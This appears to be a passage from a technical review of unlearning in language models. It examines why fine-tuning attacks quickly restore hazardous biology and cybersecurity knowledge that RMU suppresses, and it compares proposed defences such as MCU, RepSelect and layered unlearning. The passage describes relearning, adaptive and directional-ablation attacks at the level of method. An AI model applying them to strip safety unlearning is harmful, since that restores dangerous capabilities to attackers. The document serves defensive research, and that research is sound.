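The original model in the experiments by Che and colleagues provides a rough check on how much a model could learn from the training text. It got 30% of the biology questions wrong, yet the best tampering attack raised its score by only one point, while the RMU model gained 31 points. The questions that the original model missed may be harder than the rest, but a thirtyfold difference is difficult to explain unless the RMU model was regaining access to knowledge it already had.

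A better comparison is a model that was never trained on the subject. Li and colleagues had doubted that filtering hazardous text out of the training data would help much, since an attacker could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) tested this and found that the models its team had trained on filtered data substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens.

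The longest fine-tuning runs that Che and colleagues list used at most about 410,000 tokens, and RMU lost 70% of its effect. The filtered models withstood more than 700 times as much text. This ratio does not measure how much faster RMU is undone, because the models, the training text and the final scores all differ. To measure that, researchers could apply RMU to a model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data, train it and the matching filtered model on the same passages, and record both scores after every few updates.

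The gap is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it. Filtering only forces an attacker to teach the model the subject, which anyone with enough text and computing power can eventually do, while RMU lets the attacker skip most of that teaching.

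## Why small updates undo RMU and which changes slow them

A few dozen updates restore most of what RMU suppresses. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each has led to a modified form of unlearning that can be used to test it. If an explanation is right, removing the supposed cause should slow recovery more than a similar change that leaves the cause in place.

### Changes along the dominant components

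In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how activations vary between texts. They applied principal component analysis to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at a right angle to it with the most variation, and so on. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and each of the thousands of minor components accounted for very little.

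They then tracked how the activations shifted along each component during unlearning and retraining. Unlearning shifted them mostly along the dominant components, and retraining reversed those shifts, often by more than 90%. The small shifts along minor components lasted better. The pattern held for several unlearning methods, including RMU.

Two theorems offer an explanation. Let σₖ² be the variance of the original activations along component k. According to the first theorem, unlearning shifts activations along each component by an average squared distance proportional to σₖ², apart from a small noise term. According to the second, T updates of retraining reverse a share of that shift given by

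recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T)

where a is a constant. Suppose a·σₖ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. Thirty updates then reverse 95% of the shift along the dominant component and 3% along the minor one, which would need 3,000 updates to reach 95%. The formula therefore predicts a delay and no permanent protection. Xiao and colleagues add a separate argument for permanence: minor components hold details that differ from text to text, so training on one set of texts gives no consistent signal about how to restore them for another.

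Both theorems assume that the weights change so little that the activations change linearly with them, and that an update computed on one text shifts the activations for every other text by the same amount. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with RMU, which works only because training can greatly change the activations for hazardous text while barely changing those for ordinary text.

The first theorem also assumes that the training signal varies between texts in the same pattern as the original activations. For RMU, the signal for a token with original activation h₀ is h₀ − c·u. Averaged over texts with centred activations, its squared size along each direction comes from

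Σ + c²·u·uᵀ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original activations. Xiao and colleagues treat the second term as small noise. But on Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues found that RMU works only at layers where hazardous activations start out shorter than c. At those layers c² exceeds the variance along all the components put together, so the supposed noise is the larger term. It also pushes the same way at every update and therefore adds up, while the pushes that depend on the text partly cancel. Followed through, the argument puts most of RMU's change along u, a random direction with no particular tie to the dominant components.

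The measurements on RMU still need explaining. They average over all 32 layers, so they may mostly reflect how later layers react to the disturbance, and those reactions could well lie along dominant components.

The second theorem also requires that the retraining text vary along the same dominant components as the forget set. This assumption is reasonable when an attacker trains on text about the same subject.

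### Steering only the minor components

The remedy is Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Before unlearning, the developer computes the direction of the average activation on the forget set and the strongest principal components, K directions in all. Let P(h) be what remains of an activation h after removing its parts along those directions. The forget loss of the RMU version is

RMU-MCU forget loss = ‖P(h) − c·u‖²

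Training no longer cares what the activation does along the K removed directions, and it steers only the remainder toward the target vector.

In most cases, RMU-MCU would steer hazardous activations along almost the same vector as RMU does. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and the largest K in the main experiments is 32. A vector drawn evenly from all directions would have less than 1% of its squared length along 32 given directions. RMU's u is not drawn evenly, so it could lose more if the average activation points in a similar direction. The directional ablation results suggest that RMU mostly adds a vector in practice, in which case the two methods should be about equally easy to reverse.

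Xiao and colleagues tested them with Deeb and Roger's design. They retrained on 80% of the unlearned facts for 100 passes and tested on the rest. They also combined RMU with CIR and SAM. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, removes dominant components from each weight update. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) first moves the weights one small step in the direction an attacker would take, then computes the unlearning update at that point.

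In the table, accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

| | Cybersecurity, before → after retraining | Recovery fraction | MMLU | Biology, before → after retraining | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 0.90 | 52.8 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 0.62 | 45.5 |
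| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 0.87 | 49.3 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 0.58 | 46.5 |
| RMU + SAM | 28.3 → 53.5 | 0.86 | 52.7 | 27.2 → 49.0 | 0.59 | 51.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 0.76 | 64.1 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 0.55 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 0.45 | 64.7 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 0.23 | 63.5 |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 24.7 → 49.2 | 0.74 | 64.4 | 24.2 → 33.0 | 0.22 | 57.2 |

MCU alone lowered RMU's score after retraining by about one point in each subject. The test sets held only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so one point is less than half a question. MCU had a larger effect on a set of dated historical events, where the score after retraining fell from 64.3% to 54.9%, but MMLU also fell, from 56.8% to 52.0%.

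MCU helped much more when combined with CIR. It lowered the scores after retraining by seven or eight points and kept MMLU within two points of the original model's. Part of the fall in the recovery fraction comes from weaker initial unlearning, since these models started about four points higher than those with CIR alone. Combining SAM with CIR worked even better on biology but lowered MMLU by six points, and it hardly helped on cybersecurity.

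Xiao and colleagues found that RMU lowered MMLU scores far more than it had in the original paper. They used web text on biology and computing as their retain sets, which had also worked badly for Li and colleagues.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from a different method, MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be at right angles to the original ones. With CIR in place, Xiao and colleagues removed the 32 strongest directions from the MLP Breaking loss, the next 32, or 32 random ones. After retraining, the cybersecurity scores were 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. With 8 directions instead of 32, the biology scores were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. Removing the strongest directions kept scores lowest in both cases, as the explanation predicts. Unlike RMU, MLP Breaking has no fixed target vector, so this does not show that dominant components are why RMU fails.

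Xiao and colleagues also used MLP Breaking as the unlearning method when they tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. The attack raised the cybersecurity score from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone, and from 25.8% to 28.7% with CIR and MCU. The biology score rose from 20.5% to 31.8% with CIR alone, and from 23.9% to 28.0% with both. A real attacker would have little reason to do this, because anyone who has the original model already has the knowledge, but the attack is a useful test of what survives unlearning. Xiao and colleagues did not run it on RMU or RMU-MCU, and they did not try directional ablation, which RMU-MCU has no obvious way to resist.

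### RepSelect and the weight updates

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reach a similar diagnosis by looking at weight updates. They fine-tuned a model on hazardous text for 50 updates and measured how much of the change acted on the dominant components of the activations. Of the change within the 400 strongest components, 34% fell within the top 50, compared with 12.5% for an even spread. Four unlearning methods put 33% to 41% there, while RepSelect put about 6%. Unlearning and retraining thus tend to act on the same components, although most of the change from retraining lies outside the top 50. The comparison leaves out RMU because it edits too few layers for a layer-by-layer measurement.

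RepSelect adds up the gradient that would make the forget set less likely, over the whole set. It breaks this gradient into separate directions ordered by strength and shrinks the 512 strongest, then changes the weights once. On both the input and the output side of a weight matrix, a direction keeps a share

λ_min / λᵢ

where λᵢ is its strength and λ_min that of the weakest of the 512. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth on each side, so a hundredth in total. Before all this, a temporary LoRA adapter trains the model toward the hazardous behaviour, so that the gradient has something to act on.

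A short proof supports RepSelect's design by showing that if the attacker's update is proportional to the forget-set gradient, only a small share of it reaches the weak directions where RepSelect made its changes. The premise is the weak point, because the attacker trains the unlearned model, whose errors come from the unlearning itself, so its gradient can differ considerably from the original model's. In an RMU model, training will mostly push toward removing the added vector, whatever its direction.

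RepSelect held up well against retraining. On biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave each token of the correct answers a probability of 16.8% after retraining on hazardous facts, while the RepSelect model gave 3.8%, up from about 2% before retraining. Retraining the RepSelect model on 282 web documents about general biology left the probability at 2.1%, and an attacker who trained only in the weak directions reached 2.7%. MMLU fell from 64.0% to 63.8%.

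RMU was one of the baselines, but this test is weak evidence about its durability because there was almost no unlearning to reverse. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method as soon as it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. At that point, before any attack, the RMU model's answer probability was 15.9%, compared with 16.0% for the original model. When they loosened the limit by up to thirtyfold, every baseline's answer probability stayed above 11% after retraining. RepSelect's was 0.5% at the loosest limit, but its MMLU score had fallen from 71.3% to 49.4% (on a differently scored version of the test).

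Their few-shot test is more informative about RMU because they tuned the methods separately for it. They placed solved questions in front of each biology question, without changing any weights. Five solved questions raised the RMU model's score from 20.5% to 29.4%, and ten raised it to 31.8%. The original model scored 51.7% and 54.9% with the same help. Some of the RMU model's gain is the ordinary benefit of examples, but the original model gained only two points from the first five. RMU fared much worse at suppressing harmful answers about animal abuse, where five examples raised the probability of a harmful answer from 0.4% to 17.8%, compared with 20.0% for the original model.

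One ablation in the RepSelect paper complicates this explanation. The paper now recommends a variant that finds the strong directions from the retain set instead of the forget set, because that update forgets the most for a given amount of disturbance to ordinary text. If so, RepSelect may last partly because it can unlearn much more within the same limit on disturbance, and only partly because the attacker can't easily reach its changes. Another experiment supports the original explanation. With the update confined to one band of directions at a time, retraining generally recovered less when the band was weaker.

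### One mechanism for all the hazardous text

Another explanation fits RMU more closely: unlearning may install a single inhibitor that detects hazardous text and suppresses the model's response to all of it. Retraining on any part of that text would then switch off the inhibitor and restore the model's response to the rest. RMU's use of a single junk direction and the recovery of biology knowledge after training on hacking code both support this explanation.

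Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, designed a method to create several inhibitors instead of one. They split the forget set at random into subsets, here A, B and C, and unlearned them in stages:

| Stage | Unlearn | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The retain set |

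In stage 1, the model must suppress A but not B or C, which requires an inhibitor specific to A. Stage 2 adds an inhibitor that covers B and perhaps A, and stage 3 adds one that covers C and perhaps everything. If an attacker retrains on C, only the last inhibitor should switch off, so A and B should stay suppressed. Retraining on A should switch off every inhibitor that affects A, including any that also cover B and C.

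Qian and colleagues showed this asymmetry in a toy experiment. They trained a simple classifier to recognise clusters of points on a plane, then made it unlearn two groups of clusters. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on the second group raised accuracy on the first from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it to only 30%. Layering did not help in the other direction, where retraining on the first group raised accuracy on the second to 96%.

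One experiment compared ordinary and layered RMU in Zephyr-7B on WMDP. Each model was retrained on one subset of the data, using either the multiple-choice questions (eight passes) or plain text containing the same facts (five passes), and then tested on another subset. Before retraining, ordinary RMU scored 27%, 24% and 33% on subsets A, B and C. Layered RMU scored 15% on A and the same as ordinary RMU on B and C.

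| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |

Layering helped in every case where the attacker retrained on a later subset to recover an earlier one, and it helped most when the attacker retrained on C to recover A. In the opposite direction, it was mostly useless or harmful. Retraining on A or B restored C more fully than after ordinary RMU, possibly because the first two stages had trained the model to keep C.

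Layered RMU unlearns A three times, B twice and C once, so A might resist retraining in this table simply because it received the most unlearning. Its 15% score before retraining, well below guessing, fits that explanation. But if only the amount of unlearning mattered, B should recover equally well whether the attacker retrains on A or on C. With plain text, B reached 49% after retraining on A and 42% after C under layered RMU, compared with 45% and 44% under ordinary RMU. The difference was much larger on a set of MMLU subjects, where B recovered to 61% after A but only 46% after C under layered RMU, compared with 66% and 64% under ordinary RMU. So the order matters in the way the inhibitor account predicts, even if the amount of unlearning matters too.

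To test whether separate random vectors would be enough, Qian and colleagues also ran RMU with a different target vector for each subset but without stages. After retraining on C with plain text, this model scored 55% on A and 45% on B, no better than ordinary RMU. Combining separate vectors with stages lowered the scores to 29% and 34%, the best result on these subsets. RMU's random vectors tend to point in similar directions, so even separate ones overlap a good deal. Still, separate vectors alone did nothing to separate the subsets, so the subsets probably share the mechanism that detects hazardous text and triggers the response, more than the direction of the response.

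Layering reduced general ability only slightly. Both ordinary and layered RMU scored 57% on MMLU, against 58% for the original model, and the version with separate vectors scored 55%. Layering takes more computing time and needs careful tuning at every stage. It also scales badly because the model has to distinguish every pair of subsets, and the number of pairs rises from 6 with four subsets to 45 with ten.

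Stronger retraining still succeeds. When the attacker retrained on later subsets to recover earlier ones, plain text recovered an average of 10 points more than questions did. In an experiment with four subsets, plain text from the last three restored accuracy on the first to 51%, compared with 55% for ordinary RMU. An attacker who has text from the first subset needs nothing else. The experiments don't show how well retraining works with hazardous text from outside all the subsets, which most attackers would use. Since the subsets are random samples of one domain, such text may resemble the first subset as much as a later one.

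### How far the weights moved

RMU may be easy to undo simply because it leaves the weights close to where they started. *From Dormant to Deleted* found a link, in small image classifiers, between how far unlearning moves the weights and how well it lasts. Retraining from scratch without the forget set is more practical for these classifiers than for language models, so researchers can see what real removal looks like.

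The main experiments used a network trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network that had never seen them recognised just under half, and further training on the remaining pictures did not change that. Unlearned networks also recognised about half at first, but after further training on the remaining pictures alone, several recognised nearly all 500. The most fragile methods included circuit breakers, the method in the study most similar to RMU.

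Siddiqui and colleagues then measured the distance between each network's weights before and after unlearning:

distance = ‖θ_original − θ_unlearned‖

Unlearning methods that moved the weights further generally resisted retraining better. This distance predicted resistance better than whether accuracy dropped along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights.

They built two remedies on this. One adds random noise to all the weights and then repairs the network by training it on the retained pictures. The other adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted retraining much better than the existing methods, but they lowered accuracy on new pictures. Across the whole comparison, the most durable networks tended to be the least accurate.

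Distance in weight space can't be the whole cause, though. Swapping two neurons in an MLP block, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the block computes, so swapping thousands would move the weights a long way and unlearn nothing. The noise remedy probably works because noise damages everything the network has learned, and the repair restores only what the network can relearn from the retained pictures.

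This repair is hard to apply to a language model because Siddiqui and colleagues allowed 100 passes over nearly all the original training data. The equivalent for Llama or Zephyr would be much of the model's pretraining text, so the repair could take about as much compute as training a new model on filtered data. Repairing with a small retain set would take little compute, but the model would lose most of the knowledge that the set does not cover.

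Some findings also differ between language models and image classifiers. TAR kept hazardous scores low through hundreds of updates in a language model but added no resistance in the image classifiers. Training on the retain set almost completely restored the classifiers' ability to recognise the forgotten pictures, while RMU models recover poorly when trained on Wikitext, their usual retain set. This second difference is plausibly because the retained pictures included thousands of other aeroplanes, which relate to the forgotten pictures more as general biology text relates to hazardous biology than as Wikipedia does.

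It is reasonable to suspect that small updates undo RMU because RMU doesn't move the weights far, but this hasn't been tested directly. RMU edits only three MLP blocks and usually runs for a few hundred updates, so the weights probably stay close to their original values. Raising c might move them further, but the result might just be a longer junk vector, which directional ablation would remove as easily as a short one. A proper test would compare RMU models that differ in weight distance but have the same WMDP and MMLU scores.

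### Training against a simulated attacker

The remaining remedies start from the observation that ordinary RMU never meets resistance during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) added latent adversarial training to RMU, which makes unlearning a contest between two steps. The first step searches for a small disturbance δ to the model's activations that brings the hazardous output back. The second updates the weights to keep the knowledge suppressed while δ is in place. In outline:

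minimise over the weights: the largest loss that any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε can cause

The limit ε keeps the disturbance from growing so large that it would wreck any model.

Protection against disturbed activations could slow retraining because changing a model's weights also disturbs its activations. If an attacker changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the matrix's output for an input x changes by ΔW·x, which has length at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖. A model that stays unlearned under every disturbance of that output up to length ε should therefore withstand every change to the matrix with ‖ΔW‖ below ε/‖x‖. The guarantee ends once training moves the weights further, and fine-tuning changes many layers at once.

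The most effective disturbance against RMU is −c·u, which cancels the added vector. If ε is smaller than c, training never includes this disturbance. If ε is larger and the disturbance is applied after the edited layers, the model can resist it only by changing later layers, which standard RMU doesn't change.

In the comparison by Che and colleagues, adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not appear to help. The model with it recovered more of its lost accuracy than the one without it, though the addition did little harm to general ability. Settings tuned for durability might do better.

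In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou aim the disturbances at the attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) that matter most for hazardous text. Their method, ALMPU, finds these heads by giving each head adjustable multipliers, training the multipliers on the forget set, and picking the heads whose multipliers changed the most. Training then alternates between an RMU update and an update that adjusts the disturbances in those heads to push the output back toward the original model's.

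They report that ALMPU outlasted RMU and the other baselines on WMDP biology when they fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on various numbers of forget-set examples. Ten examples brought the RMU model back to 48.4%, compared with 64.6% for the original. It is less clear why ALMPU would last longer. They say that the RMU update doesn't use the disturbances, and that the disturbances are trained with the weights held fixed. If so, nothing the simulated attacker finds can affect the weights. Either the training code differs from this description or the benefit has another source, such as leaving the disturbances in the finished model.

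SAM simulates a single step of the attack directly on the weights. When Xiao and colleagues added it to plain RMU, the score after retraining changed by about one point in either direction. When Sondej and colleagues added it to NPO, the answer probability after retraining was 15.6%, slightly worse than the 14.8% without it. One simulated step may be too few to protect a model against dozens of real ones. TAR simulates much longer attacks and resisted retraining far better in a language model, but it damaged general ability much more than RMU did.
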